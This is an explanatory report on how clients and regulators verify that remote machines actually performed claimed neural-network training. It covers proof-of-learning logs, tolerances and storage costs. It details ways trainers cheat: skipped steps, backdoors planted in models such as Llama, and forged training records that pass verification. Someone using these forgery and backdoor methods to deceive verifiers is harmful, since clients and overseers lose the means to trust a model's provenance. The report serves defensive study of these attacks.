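# Verifying that a remote machine did the training work it claims

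## What a remote trainer claims and how the claim can be false

Training a neural network means adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its answers, until the answers fit a set of examples. Training a large model takes more computing power than most people and companies own, so they often use machines that somebody else controls. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) lists Replicate, Together AI, Amazon SageMaker and OpenAI's fine-tuning service among the businesses that train models for clients. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, more specialised dataset. The client gets back a file of weights, or only access to a model, along with a statement about how the model was produced. This report calls the remote party that makes the statement the trainer, and whoever checks it the verifier.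 Some papers call the trainer a prover, worker, node, peer or miner, and the verifier an auditor or validator.

### Steps, checkpoints and hashes

Training proceeds in steps. At each step the machine runs the model on some examples, measures the error, or loss, and computes the gradient: for every weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight grew. It then moves each weight a little the other way:

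new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient

The learning rate is a small number that the trainer or client picks beforehand. For example, a model with a single weight of 2, which multiplies the input, outputs 6 for the input 3. If the correct output is 9, the squared error is (6 − 9)² = 9 and the gradient is 2 × (6 − 9) × 3 = −18. With a learning rate of 0.01, the new weight is 2 + 0.18 = 2.18, and the output rises to 6.54.

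In practice, each step uses a batch of examples and averages their gradients. If the batch also includes a second example, input 1 with right answer 2, the model already gets it right, so its gradient is zero, the average is −9, and the weight moves only to 2.09. The resulting weights therefore depend on which examples are in each batch. They also depend on the order of the batches, so anyone who wants to repeat a training run needs to know both. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) gives the length of a run as the number of epochs, or full passes through the dataset, times the number of steps in each. Three epochs over 100,000 examples in batches of 16 thus take 3 × 6,250 = 18,750 steps.

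In most training programs, the formula also uses running totals of past gradients. These totals are called the optimizer state, after the optimizer, the part of the program that applies the gradients. In the simplest version, momentum, the machine adds the new gradient to nine-tenths of the old total and uses the result in place of the gradient. If the total was −10 before the step above, it becomes −9 + 0.9 × (−10) = −18, and the weight goes to 2.18 instead of 2.09. A verifier who has the right weight and batch but not the running total will compute the wrong new weight. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) notes that the widely used Adam optimizer keeps two such values per weight, which makes its state twice the size of the weights.

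A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights, and usually of the optimizer state, at a given step. At four bytes per number, the weights and Adam state of a model with eight billion weights take up about 96 gigabytes. Saving a checkpoint every 125 steps divides the 18,750-step run into 150 segments, where a segment is the steps between two neighbouring checkpoints.

Files of that size are awkward to send around. A hash function reduces any file to a short string of fixed length; SHA-256, a common choice, produces 256 bits. NIST, the US standards institute, calls such a function secure when nobody can feasibly find a file that fits a given hash, or two different files with the same hash. The smallest change to the input scrambles the output. A full stop at the end of "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" flips 111 of the 224 bits of its hash under SHA-224, a close relative. Hashing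 is cheap next to training: Arun and colleagues needed around 15 seconds for the weights and optimizer state of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on an Apple M3 chip. The drawback is that a hash reveals only whether two files are identical. The weights 2.18 and 2.1800001 have unrelated hashes, so two honest machines that differ in the last digit look as far apart as an honest machine and a fraudulent one. (In December Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms, and no published attack breaks the full SHA-256.)

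A hash can serve as a commitment. If a provider sends the client the hash of checkpoint 40 on Monday and the client asks for the checkpoint on Friday, only the original file will match the hash. In *OVIG* (2026), a scheme for outsourcing the later stages of a model's training, the provider commits to the final weights and its stored evidence before anyone draws the random numbers that select the parts for audit, so it cannot alter just those parts afterward. But a commitment only fixes what the trainer recorded, and the record may still be false.

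The trainer can commit to many files with one hash by building a Merkle tree. With four checkpoints, it hashes each to get A, B, C and D. It then hashes A and B together into AB, C and D into CD, and AB and CD into a single root, which it sends to the verifier. To prove later that the third checkpoint belongs to the set, the trainer sends that checkpoint along with D and AB. The verifier computes C, then CD, then the root, and checks that it matches the root it received earlier. The proof needs two extra hashes for four checkpoints and only ten for 1,024.

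### Who checks, and what they can see

A client may hire a provider for a whole training job. Srivastava and colleagues imagine an education start-up that pays a company with the hardware to fine-tune a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on the start-up's teaching data. The start-up knows the dataset, the starting model and the settings because it specified them, but it does not see the machines. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) deals with proprietary models such as GPT and Gemini, where the client also never receives the weights and can use the tuned model only through the provider's interface. In this paper's scheme, the provider publishes a hash of the base model before signing any contract, which commits it to a particular starting model without revealing that model.

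A client that hires a remote trainer usually can't repeat the training itself, so most schemes bring in other parties to help verify it. Srivastava and colleagues add an auditor with enough hardware to redo the training and a judge who can redo only about one epoch. *OVIG* uses an audit committee with an odd number of members. Arun and colleagues let the client give the same job to several providers and act as a referee, who has little computing power and decides which providers are wrong when they disagree.

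In a shared run, many contributors train one model. Each takes the current weights, computes an update (a gradient, or the difference made by several local steps) and sends it to a coordinator. The coordinator combines the updates and also checks them, unless the network leaves checking to separate validators. How much a check can achieve depends on who has the data. Jia and colleagues describe workers who receive a few batches from the model's owner, take some steps and report back. The owner has the same weights and batches, so it could recompute any update. In federated learning, the data stays with the contributors. For example, hospitals might train a joint model on patient records that may not leave the building. The coordinator receives only the updates and can't recompute them without the records.

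Some shared runs let strangers join and reward them for taking part. For example, *grail-v0* (templarresearch) describes an open network for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scored attempts. The network's code and training loop are public and its metrics stream live, so an outsider can watch the whole run.

A developer may also train a model on its own machines, publish it, and describe how it was trained. The verifier then has no contract with the developer, and may be a reader, a regulator, or a court deciding who owns a copied model. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) sorts these cases by what the developer discloses. With open training, the verifier has the data, the procedure, the settings and the weights. With open weights, it has the model and the evaluation data but not the training data, and with an API it has only the model's answers. In the paper's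 own method, the trainer keeps a signed log during training. With open training, this method lets a verifier check which data went in and that test data stayed out. With open weights, the verifier can check only that test data stayed out, and with an API it can check neither.

Developers have reasons to disclose little. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) mentions intellectual property and data protection, and adds that the verifier often lacks the resources to repeat the training anyway. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a way for regulators to check whether training obeyed the rules without seeing the data or the weights. The developer saves its settings, the sequence of data batches and periodic snapshots of the weights, and a neutral computing cluster that both sides trust replays the parts the regulator selects.

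### Effort, correctness and usefulness

A trainer may be claiming that it spent computing effort, that it carried out the stated computation correctly, or that the result is useful. People confuse these claims and can easily mistake a check on one for a check on another. Jia and colleagues require a proof-of-learning, a training log from which others can recompute chosen parts, to establish both effort and correctness, which they list as separate properties. In *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2025) found no existing mechanism for a developer to prove that it had invested the computing resources a model required. Under the same heading, they discuss a test of usefulness that checks whether a model's loss is close to the best achievable. A model can pass this test no matter who did the training.

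A provider can deliver a useful model without doing the contracted training by downloading someone else's finished model and presenting it as the result. A contributor can also submit correct numbers without computing them. For example, if a coordinator gives two contributors the same batch as a cross-check, one can copy the other's update, and the copy will match exactly if the coordinator recomputes it.

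Training can take real effort and be done correctly without producing anything useful. The client may have ordered a bad run, and a provider who follows that order exactly has still earned the fee. For example, with a learning rate of 0.3, the weight in the one-weight model trained on the two-example batch jumps from 2 to 4.7, then to −0.7. The best value is 2.9, and every step doubles the distance from it.

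A verifier should worry most about a trainer that does real work and produces a useful model but doesn't run the computation it claims. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) looks at companies that promise differentially private training, which limits how much the model can reveal about any one person's record, chiefly by adding noise to the gradients. A trainer that secretly leaves out the noise does nearly the same amount of work and usually gets a better model, but it breaks its promise to everyone whose data it used.

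Testing the finished model may not expose a backdoor planted during training. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) proves that, for networks meeting certain conditions, a trainer can plant a backdoor while barely changing the probability distribution from which the weights are drawn. The trainer keeps a secret input vector to which the model responds almost exactly as it does to an input of zeros, and can use it to produce misleading inputs far more powerful than anyone else's. No test lets someone without the secret reliably distinguish the model from an honestly trained one.

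Recomputing the training checks correctness directly, but only if the original task fully specifies the computation. In *OVIG*, the client publishes a task that fixes the starting checkpoint, the dataset, the batch schedule, the optimizer, the update rule, the randomness and the numerical settings. If the task specifies only "three epochs on our data", many different final models are consistent with it, and a mismatch between the trainer's model and the recomputed one proves little.

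### Ways to cheat

The simplest fraud is to train for fewer steps. Jin and colleagues give the example of a client who pays for three epochs over 100,000 examples and receives a model trained for one epoch on 50,000. With a batch size of 16, that is 3,125 steps instead of 18,750, or a sixth of the work. The model may still pass rough checks but do worse on unusual cases. The provider can also truncate the batches or change the agreed settings.

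The trainer can also run a cheaper computation than the one the client ordered. It might start from a weaker base model, switch to a smaller model partway through, or do the arithmetic at lower precision than agreed.

Free-riders are contributors to a shared run who skip the training but want the reward or the finished model. They have to fake an update, and can do so by resending an old one, copying a neighbour's, or inventing numbers of a plausible size. Resending an old update does harm even though it was once correct. For example, when the weight in the one-weight model has reached its best value of 2.9, the true gradient on the two-example batch is zero, but a contributor who resends the gradient of −9 from the start of training moves the weight past it to 2.99. Free-riders also have more sophisticated methods.

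Other frauds save no work and are meant to change what the model learns. In Srivastava and colleagues' example, the trainer might slip misinformation into the start-up's data or give the model a backdoor that pushes a political agenda in response to particular prompts. Jin and colleagues describe an employee of the provider who adds examples to the training set to create such a backdoor, then removes them after training. A developer who publishes a model can also raise its test scores by secretly training it on the test questions.

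Arun and colleagues distinguish a lazy trainer, which trains for less time than it claims, from a malicious one, which poisons the data or inserts a backdoor. Random checks are more likely to catch a lazy trainer because it has to skip many segments of the run to save much money. Skipping one segment in 150 cuts the bill by less than one percent. If it skips 30 percent of the segments and the verifier recomputes ten at random, the verifier catches it about 97 times in 100. A malicious trainer is willing to pay for the full run and may alter only a single step. Ten segments chosen at random from 150 include that step only about 7 times in 100.

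Jin and colleagues planted two known backdoors in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model by modifying four of its layers. When they recomputed the affected parts, both backdoors produced large deviations from the clean values. This is encouraging, but choosing which parts to recompute is difficult. Methods that only check for skipped work may miss subtler fraud. In vTune, for instance, the client hides marked examples in the training data and later tests whether the model has learned them. Jin and colleagues object that this catches only a provider who skipped the fine-tuning completely. A mismatch also doesn't always mean fraud, since a failing chip can corrupt an update.

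A verifier usually starts with a record of checkpoints and data order, which lets it recompute chosen segments of the run. Attackers have learned to forge these records, and defenders have developed repairs. Recomputation works best when different machines produce the same numbers, and it is harder when a run spread over many GPUs (the chips that do most training) has to be replayed on one. The verifier must also decide how much of the work to repeat. A client who can repeat very little can hire two trainers and, if their results disagree, have a referee with little computing power find the operation where their computations first differ. Coordinators of shared runs need to detect updates that involved no training, and in open runs they also need to score what each contributor adds. Cryptographic proofs and attested hardware (chips that sign a statement of which program they ran) can spare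 the verifier the recomputation, though the proofs require far more computing from the trainer.

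## Keeping a record of training that others can check

A verifier can learn little from finished weights about how they were produced. But training also produces thousands of intermediate sets of weights, and a trainer can save some of them and give them to the verifier. Jia and colleagues based their proof-of-learning on this in 2021, and Reuel and colleagues credit them with the first formal definition of such a proof for AI models.

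A proof-of-learning log is not a mathematical proof. Jia and colleagues wanted checking the log to take less computation than the training itself, and forging it to take at least as much as the training. They intended it for the owner of a stolen model who has to prove ownership in court, and for a company that spreads its training over machines it doesn't trust. In both cases, the only change to the training program is the added logging.

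### What the trainer saves

In their main experiment, they trained ResNet-20, a small image classifier, on the 50,000 training pictures in CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny pictures in ten classes. The run lasted 200 epochs of 390 steps, or 78,000 steps, with 128 pictures in each batch. They trained the much larger ResNet-50 for just as long on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes.

The record has four parts. The trainer saves the weights every k steps, so a run of 78,000 steps with k = 100 yields 780 checkpoints. For every step, it records the dataset positions of the examples in the batch. It adds a hash of the batch's contents, which Jia and colleagues call a signature, so that it can't later put different examples at the same positions. It also lists the settings, such as the architecture, the loss, the optimizer and the learning rate at each step.

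A verifier needs everything that influenced a step, which in practice can be more than these four parts. Jia and colleagues' published code trains with momentum, so it saves the optimizer state with each checkpoint. *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026), a scheme for scientists who check each other's training runs, also saves the state of the random alterations that many programs make to their training examples. *OVIG* requires a shorter record. Its public task already fixes the batch schedule, so the provider only has to keep the training state at regular intervals.

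Before publishing the record, the trainer encrypts it with the verifier's public key. Only the verifier has the private key needed to decrypt it, so a thief can't copy the record and present it as his own. The trainer then signs the encrypted file and publishes the file or the signature with a timestamp, for instance on a public ledger. If two parties later claim the same model, the verifier can check who published first, though this helps the owner only if they published before the thief did.

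The trainer may not want to publish its data. In that case it publishes only the batch hashes and hands over the batches that the verifier asks for, which Jia and colleagues call lazy verification. It still gives away more than one might expect. If the verifier recomputes Q segments of k steps in each of E epochs, and an epoch has S steps, the share of the dataset it can expect to see is

1 − (1 − Q × k / S)^E

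With k = 100, Q = 1 and S = 390, the verifier sees 59 percent of the examples after three epochs and practically all of them after 200. Lazy verification keeps the data from the public, and from the verifier until a dispute arises, but checking a long run reveals nearly all of it to the verifier.

### Where the training started

Someone who stole a trained model could train it for a few more steps, log those steps accurately, and claim that the first checkpoint was a lucky random initialization. Every logged segment would pass verification, so the verifier also has to establish where the first weights came from.

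Training programs usually draw the starting weights of each layer from a known bell-shaped or uniform distribution. The verifier can check that the weights fit the claimed distribution with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the distribution of the actual weights and the claimed one. The test gives a p-value, the probability that weights drawn from the claimed distribution would show a gap at least that large. The verifier rejects the record if any layer's p-value falls below a chosen level. The trainer must also pick the distribution from a public list, or a thief could invent one that fits the stolen weights.

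The test is very sensitive. At a significance level of 0.01, Jia and colleagues found that at least one layer of ResNet-20 failed after seven training steps on average, when the model classified 10.5 percent of the pictures correctly, compared with 10 percent for guessing. ResNet-50 failed after a single step. Honest trainers can also fail, because each layer has a one-percent chance of a false alarm. A network with 20 independently drawn layers would fail about 18 times in 100 even with a perfectly random start. Jia and colleagues recommend a correction for multiple tests only when the layers are not independent, but a verifier who rejects on any single layer needs one in either case.

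Much training today starts from an existing model, whose weights will fail the test for random starting weights. In this case the trainer also supplies a proof-of-learning for the starting model, which may in turn rest on another, forming a chain of records back to a random start. The verifier keeps a list of the records it has already checked to avoid rechecking them. The chance that an honest chain passes is the product of the chances for its links, so three records that each pass 98 percent of the time pass together 94 percent of the time. Jia and colleagues expected this to limit the scheme for long chains. A client who has ordered the fine-tuning of a particular model doesn't need the chain, because they can compare the first checkpoint with that model.

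### Recomputing the largest changes

Once the start has passed, the verifier goes through the record one epoch at a time:

1. It measures how far the weights moved between each pair of neighbouring checkpoints.
2. It picks the Q segments with the largest movement.
3. For each of these, it checks the data against the hashes, loads the checkpoint at the start of the segment, and runs the k training steps with the recorded batches and settings.
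4. It measures the distance between its own weights and the checkpoint at the end of the segment, and rejects the whole record if the distance exceeds the tolerance.

The usual distance is the l2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between the two sets of weights. If a model has two weights, and the trainer reports 2.00 and 1.00 where the verifier gets 2.03 and 1.04, the distance is 0.05.

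Verifiers check the largest movements because honest training proceeds in small steps, while a forger who takes a shortcut has to cover the missing distance somewhere. Jia and colleagues tested this with a spliced record, in which a thief trains a new model from a random start for a while, then jumps to the stolen model and fine-tunes it for one epoch. Every step except the jump is genuine. The jump was far larger than any honest step, about as large as the distance between two unrelated models. A verifier who recomputed only the largest step of each epoch, 200 steps in all, would therefore find it, whereas 200 steps chosen at random would include it with a probability of 1 in 390.

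The rule is good at finding this forgery because the forgery contains one enormous step. It is much less effective against a trainer who slips a poisoned batch into an otherwise honest run, since the resulting update may be of ordinary size and the verifier would then never check it. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up by largely the same team, points out that the largest updates can be valid even when others are not. The original paper already mentions that a forger who knows Q could produce Q large but genuine updates per epoch to draw the verifier's attention, and suggests also checking some randomly chosen segments.

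### Setting the tolerance

An honest trainer and an honest verifier rarely get exactly the same weights, because the hardware and its low-level software introduce small differences into the arithmetic. The tolerance has to be larger than the distance these differences produce, which is called the reproduction error. It also has to be smaller than the distance between two models that different parties trained independently with the same architecture and data, called the reference distance. Jia and colleagues write the rule as

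largest reproduction error < tolerance < reference distance

They measured reference distances of 71.4 for ResNet-20 and 58.2 for ResNet-50. Fang and colleagues repeated the measurement and got 71.5 and 58.1, and also found that the weights of a trained ResNet-20 are only about 55.5 from zero. Two unrelated sets of weights, each that far from zero, would be about 78 apart. Independently trained models therefore differ nearly as much as unrelated sets of weights would, even though they do the same job about equally well.

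The reproduction error is given here as a fraction of the reference distance, so 0 means a perfect match and 1 means an unrelated model. When Jia and colleagues recomputed the CIFAR-10 run one step at a time, starting each step from the saved weights, the largest error was about 0.001. When they repeated the whole run from the same starting weights, with the same batches in the same order, the error was about 0.96, because tiny differences had grown over 78,000 steps. The verifier therefore needs intermediate checkpoints, since comparing only the final weights would lead it to reject honest trainers' claims.

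They also tried the PyTorch setting that restricts a program to deterministic operations. For the whole CIFAR-10 run, this lowered the error to about 0.57, but it made training much slower and reduced accuracy by more than one percentage point. It didn't lower the error for ResNet-50. On CIFAR-10, saving a checkpoint about once per epoch lowered the error more than the deterministic setting did, without slowing training. The learning rate had little effect on the error until they raised it to 1, where training became unstable and the error rose sharply.

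The range of tolerances the rule allows depends on the length of the segments. In *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021) reran the experiment with segments of 100 steps (k = 100) and found honest errors of 0.033 on CIFAR-10 and 0.333 on CIFAR-100. In absolute terms, the tolerance must then lie between 2.4 and 71 for ResNet-20 and between 19 and 58 for ResNet-50. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) say in a blog post, *Arbitrating the integrity of stochastic gradient descent with proof-of-learning*, that in practice they set the tolerance two orders of magnitude below the reference distance, which is about 0.7 for ResNet-20. Single steps pass this comfortably, but by Zhang and colleagues' figures honest segments of 100 steps would fail, so a verifier who adopts this rule of thumb must also keep the segments short.

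An honest trainer also has to pass every comparison, and there are 200 of them when Q = 1. If each has a 99.9 percent chance of passing, the full record passes only 82 percent of the time. The tolerance must therefore exceed the largest error that honest training produces. A verifier who sets it near the average error will reject nearly every honest trainer.

A single tolerance for the whole run is crude. Fang and colleagues point out that using one means assuming the noise behaves the same way at every step. Zhang and colleagues observed that errors from honest training are usually larger early in the run than late, so a tolerance wide enough for the first epochs is looser than necessary for the last ones. Nguyen and colleagues address part of this problem by dividing the error by the distance the weights moved during the segment. Their verifier finds the tolerance by training the model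 once and recomputing segments of that run.

That preparation takes a lot of computation. In tests on models with 100,000 to 500,000 weights, Nguyen and colleagues reported that verification took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computation as one training run. Most of that went to the verifier's own run, while recomputing the segments took under 1.5 seconds per submission. The original scheme has a similar overhead that is easy to miss, because measuring a reference distance means training at least two models to the end. Jia and colleagues mention less demanding ways to choose the tolerance, such as taking the average size of a few training updates or using a range set by law. Otherwise, the preparation is worthwhile only when a verifier can use it for many submissions.

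### What checking and storing cost

With the tolerance in place, the verifier recomputes Q segments of k steps in each of E epochs, so its work is

E × Q × k steps

Training took E × S steps, so the verifier repeats a fraction Q × k / S of the run. For the 78,000-step run with k = 100 and Q = 1, that is 20,000 steps, or 26 percent of the training. With Q = 3, the most whole segments that fit in an epoch, it is 77 percent.

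Jia and colleagues suggest that trainers could use the checkpoints they already save once per epoch, so that the record needs no extra storage. But then k = 390 and each epoch is a single segment, so even with Q = 1 the verifier repeats the entire run, and choosing the largest segment serves no purpose. Halving k halves the verifier's work but doubles the number of checkpoints.

The storage figures below cover only the weights of ResNet-50. The layer sizes in Jia and colleagues' code add up to about 23.7 million weights, which take up 95 megabytes per checkpoint at four bytes per weight.

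| Steps per segment (k) | Segments checked per epoch (Q) | Steps repeated | Share of training | Checkpoints | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 200 | 0.3% | 78,000 | 7.4 TB |
| 12 | 1 | 2,400 | 3% | 6,500 | 616 GB |
| 100 | 1 | 20,000 | 26% | 780 | 74 GB |
| 100 | 3 | 60,000 | 77% | 780 | 74 GB |
| 390 | 1 | 78,000 | 100% | 200 | 19 GB |

Saving the momentum values as well roughly doubles the storage. ResNet-20 needs far less, because its 270,000 weights take up about one megabyte, and 780 checkpoints fit into 0.84 gigabytes. Jia and colleagues also propose saving the weights at two bytes per number, which halves the storage and, they report, adds very little error.

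The proportions change for a fine-tuning job on a large language model, which runs for few epochs with many steps in each. In the earlier example, three epochs were divided into 150 segments of 125 steps. With Q = 1 the verifier repeats only 375 steps, or 2 percent of the run, but it checks only three segments. If the model has eight billion weights and the trainer also saves the Adam state, the 150 checkpoints take up about 14 terabytes.

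Keeping hashes instead of weights would save a great deal of space, but Jia and colleagues decided against it because a verifier can't apply a tolerance to hashes. Later schemes get around the problem by hashing only the trainer's own checkpoints. In *SciCheck*, the trainer puts the Merkle root of each epoch's checkpoints on a shared ledger, keeps the segments that are then selected at random, and deletes the rest. The verifier checks the selected segments against the root and, as before, compares its own result with them by distance. Nguyen and colleagues needed 5 to 17 times less storage this way than if they had kept every checkpoint. However, nobody can check a deleted segment later, which matters if a dispute arises years after the training.

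### Why forging seemed as costly as training

Keeping such a record is worthwhile only if a forger can't produce an acceptable one with less work than training takes. Jia and colleagues assumed a strong forger who has the final weights, the architecture, the settings and the whole dataset, and who may alter the data. The forger lacks the original starting weights, the order of the batches and the random numbers used during training. They argued that the forger can build a sequence of checkpoints in only two directions, backwards from the stolen final weights or forwards from a new start, and examined both.

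Going backwards means undoing gradient descent. For each step the forger has to find earlier weights that satisfy

earlier weights − learning rate × gradient at the earlier weights = later weights

In a model with a single weight, working backward from a later weight to the earlier one can be easy. Suppose the gradient at weight w is 10w − 29, the learning rate is 0.01 and the later weight is 2.09. Then 0.9w + 0.29 = 2.09, so the earlier weight was 2. Deep networks have no such formula. The forger has to guess the earlier weights, compute the gradient there, see how far off the result is, and guess again. Each guess takes as much gradient computation as an honest training step, so forging a record this way can't take less computation than producing an honest one of the same length.

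A forger could try to shorten the backward path by taking bigger steps. Jia and colleagues tested this on LeNet-5, a small network for recognising handwritten digits, by undoing 50 steps after five epochs of training and repeating the experiment 35 times. With learning rates above 0.0001, the error a verifier would see grew quickly after a few steps. The solver also needed at least ten times as many gradient computations as training did. On the two ResNets, 50 backward steps gave errors of 0.048 and 0.016 of the reference distance, well above those of honest single steps. The backward path also has to end at weights that look random. When they undid all 50 steps of a short CIFAR-10 run, the resulting weights did not look random, with a lowest p-value of around 10⁻²⁸ in the test of the starting weights.

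They supported these results with an argument from entropy, a measure of how many outcomes a random process can have. If the hardware noise at each step is independent and always has the same distribution, every step adds the same amount of entropy, so the number of possible paths grows exponentially with the number of steps. With only two equally likely outcomes per step, there would be 1,024 possible paths after ten steps and 2 to the power of 78,000 after the full run. The backward process has at least as much entropy as the forward one, and more if several earlier states could have led to the same later one. A forger therefore has practically no chance of finding the trainer's exact path.

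The entropy argument does not show that records are hard to forge. A forger needs only some path that the verifier accepts, not the trainer's own path, and the number of possible paths gives no reason to think that acceptable ones are hard to find. The argument also relies on the same noise that forces the verifier to allow a tolerance. If the arithmetic were perfectly reproducible, the entropy in the theorem would be zero, and the forger's only handicap would be not knowing the starting weights and the batch order. Jia and colleagues nevertheless welcomed the prospect of reducing this noise, because it would make records easier to check.

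They considered two ways to forge a record in the forward direction. One is the spliced record, which the check of the largest steps exposes. The other is to steer a new training run towards the stolen weights by adding a term to the loss that penalises distance from them. But the verifier recomputes each step with the loss in the record, so the forger would have to list the stolen weights among his settings before he had supposedly produced them. He could instead alter the training data to steer the run the same way, but when they tried this, it took far more computation than training.

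These analyses cover particular strategies and are backed by experiments on small networks. Jia and colleagues knew of no way to prove that undoing training always takes at least as much computation as training itself. They offered this as a conjecture, limited to numerical root-finding methods. Fang and colleagues later wrote that the original work had no formal analysis of security, and that a proof would require answers to open questions in learning theory, such as whether knowing a network's final weights reduces the computation needed to find a valid path to them. A forger may also use a method that neither undoes training nor repeats it. Zhang and colleagues noted in August 2021 that the claim about how much computation forgery takes had no proof, and presented forged records that passed the check and took less time to make than honest training.

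## How training records are forged and what repairs exist

A forged record has to pass two checks. The initial weights must look random, and when the verifier replays a segment, the result must be within the tolerance of the next checkpoint. Researchers call a false record a spoof if it passes both checks and takes less computation than honest training. Zhang and colleagues published the first successful spoofs. Their forger has the stolen final weights and may alter the training data. Jia and colleagues had also allowed their hypothetical attacker to alter the data.

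### Checkpoints closer together than the tolerance

The idea came from adversarial examples, which are pictures altered too slightly to notice but enough to make a model give a wrong answer. A forger can search for similar changes that make a batch of pictures produce a chosen update. In the most direct version, the forger trains honestly for a short while, then alters one batch to try to make a single step jump to the stolen weights. This failed. On CIFAR-10, after about as much computing time as honest training takes, the error was still 0.28 of the reference distance, compared with 0.033 for honest segments.

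The version that worked avoids large jumps between checkpoints. The forger chooses starting weights that fit the claimed random distribution but lie as close as possible to the stolen ones, then spaces the other checkpoints evenly in between, with every gap smaller than the tolerance. The forger then alters the pictures in each batch until the gradient on them almost vanishes. When the verifier replays a segment, the weights barely move, so they end within the tolerance of the next checkpoint and the segment passes. Making a gradient vanish is much easier than pointing it in a particular direction, because it only takes pictures that the model already classifies well. On CIFAR-10, a few rounds of adjustment cut the loss on a batch from 0.43 to 0.04 and the squared length of the gradient from 61 to 0.12.

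Zhang and colleagues count one gradient computation for running a forged step and three for each of ten rounds of adjustment, which makes 31. The honest run takes 78,000 steps with one gradient computation each, so the spoof is cheaper if it has fewer than

78,000 / 31 ≈ 2,516 steps

The forger can claim a run this short, but with too few steps the gaps become too wide. To save work, Zhang and colleagues also adjusted all 100 batches of a segment together, which is possible because the weights hardly change within it. In theory this raises the limit to 251,600 steps, but 100 batches did not fit into the GPU's memory at once, so the actual gain was much smaller. They measured these ranges, within which the spoof passed and took less time to make than the honest record:

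| Dataset | Honest steps | Forged steps, batches adjusted singly | Forged steps, batches adjusted together |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 78,000 | 1,000–4,000 | 1,000–6,000 |
| CIFAR-100 | 78,000 | 1,300–1,700 | 1,500–4,000 |
| ImageNet, ten classes | 20,200 | 500–3,000 | 500–18,000 |

On the ImageNet subset, the forged run can have nearly as many steps as the honest one, so requiring a minimum number of steps would not expose it. The forger also finished sooner on a Tesla T4, the weakest of the four GPUs tested, than the honest trainer did on a V100, the strongest.

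The attack only works if the verifier doesn't know the dataset beforehand. A client who supplied the pictures will see that the altered ones have different hashes, but the verifier in an ownership dispute may have nothing to compare them with. The forgery still succeeded when the honest trainer and the forger used separate parts of CIFAR-10, so that neither dataset was an altered copy of the other.

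### Forging with almost no computation

Fang and colleagues could not get the single jump to work either. They argue that altered pictures can produce only a tiny share of all possible updates, because a CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 whole numbers between 0 and 255, while an update to ResNet-20 consists of 270,000 continuous values. That compares the update with one picture, but a batch of 128 pictures has 393,216 numbers, so the count alone doesn't rule the jump out. Still, neither team found a batch that produced it.

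Fang and colleagues reproduced the attack with vanishing gradients, but only for long segments. Programs add small values in some layers for numerical stability, and these keep the gradient from reaching zero. The attack therefore fails when the tolerance is small, as it can be when segments are short. On CIFAR-100, Zhang and colleagues had used segments of 100 steps and a tolerance of a tenth of the reference distance. When Fang and colleagues made both ten times smaller, the search for suitable pictures no longer converged. They argue that the verifier should set the segment length, so a forger can't count on long segments.

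They also found that the attack takes more computation, which they measured in forward passes. A forward pass runs the model once on a batch. Computing the gradient takes about two more, so an honest step takes three. Each round of adjustment requires the derivative of a gradient, and when they timed Zhang and colleagues' code, a round took as long as 43 forward passes. With ten rounds, a forged step takes 431, which lowers the break-even point from 2,516 steps to about 540. The forgery needs 1,000 steps on CIFAR-10, so by this estimate it would take more computation than honest training. By Zhang and colleagues' timings, however, forging is faster for up to 4,000 steps. The number of rounds a batch needs may explain part of the disagreement.

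Fang and colleagues' infinitesimal update attack makes the dispute less important because it needs no altered data. The forger again places checkpoints along the line between a random start and the stolen weights, but reports a learning rate close to zero, so the weights barely move during the replay, whatever the data. If the start is 70 away from the stolen ResNet-20 weights and the record has 780 segments, neighboring checkpoints are about 0.09 apart. That is within the tolerance Fang and colleagues used, which was 0.008 of the reference distance, or 0.57 for this network. Their forged records passed on both CIFAR datasets even though the verifier replayed every update. Computing the points on the line takes no more computation than one forward pass per segment, while 100 honest steps take as much as 300 forward passes.

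A client whose order fixes the learning rate would spot this forgery immediately, but a thief in an ownership dispute reports his own settings. Lowering the tolerance a little doesn't solve the problem, because the thief can add checkpoints to shrink the gaps further.

Fang and colleagues also carried out an attack that Jia and colleagues had foreseen, which targets verifiers that check only the Q largest updates of each epoch. The forger uses a high learning rate for Q genuine updates and fills the rest of the epoch with points on a line. If every step has its own checkpoint and Q is 5, forging an epoch of 390 steps takes 405 forward passes instead of 1,170. In their experiment with Q = 5, the verifier always picked the five genuine updates and would have had to check more than five to find a false one. The forger must know Q, but the verifier has no reason to reveal it.

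### What a proof of security would need

Fang and colleagues traced these weaknesses to three assumptions, which they call reproducibility, representativeness and cheapness.

Reproducibility means that the replay of an honest step always lands within a known distance of the recorded result. For any share of honest steps the verifier wants to accept, there is provably a smallest tolerance that achieves it, and for any share of forged steps it is willing to let through, there is provably a largest tolerance. If the smallest exceeds the largest, no tolerance meets both targets. To calculate either, the verifier would need to know how the noise is distributed at each step. That distribution depends on the weights, the hardware and the software, and there is no precise model of it.

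Representativeness means a verifier can find a smaller set of updates whose validity guarantees that all the others are valid. A verifier that checks the largest updates judges each one separately, whereas a representative set would have to reflect how updates depend on one another. Finding such a set requires knowing which steps of a run are necessary for its outcome, which researchers who study optimizers have not settled.

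Someone who has the final weights and the data should not be able to produce a fully valid record with less computation, on average, than honest training takes. Some simple models have a loss with a single lowest point, and everyone who trains them to the end arrives there. The loss of a deep network has many low points, and it is still an open question whether knowing one of them helps a forger.

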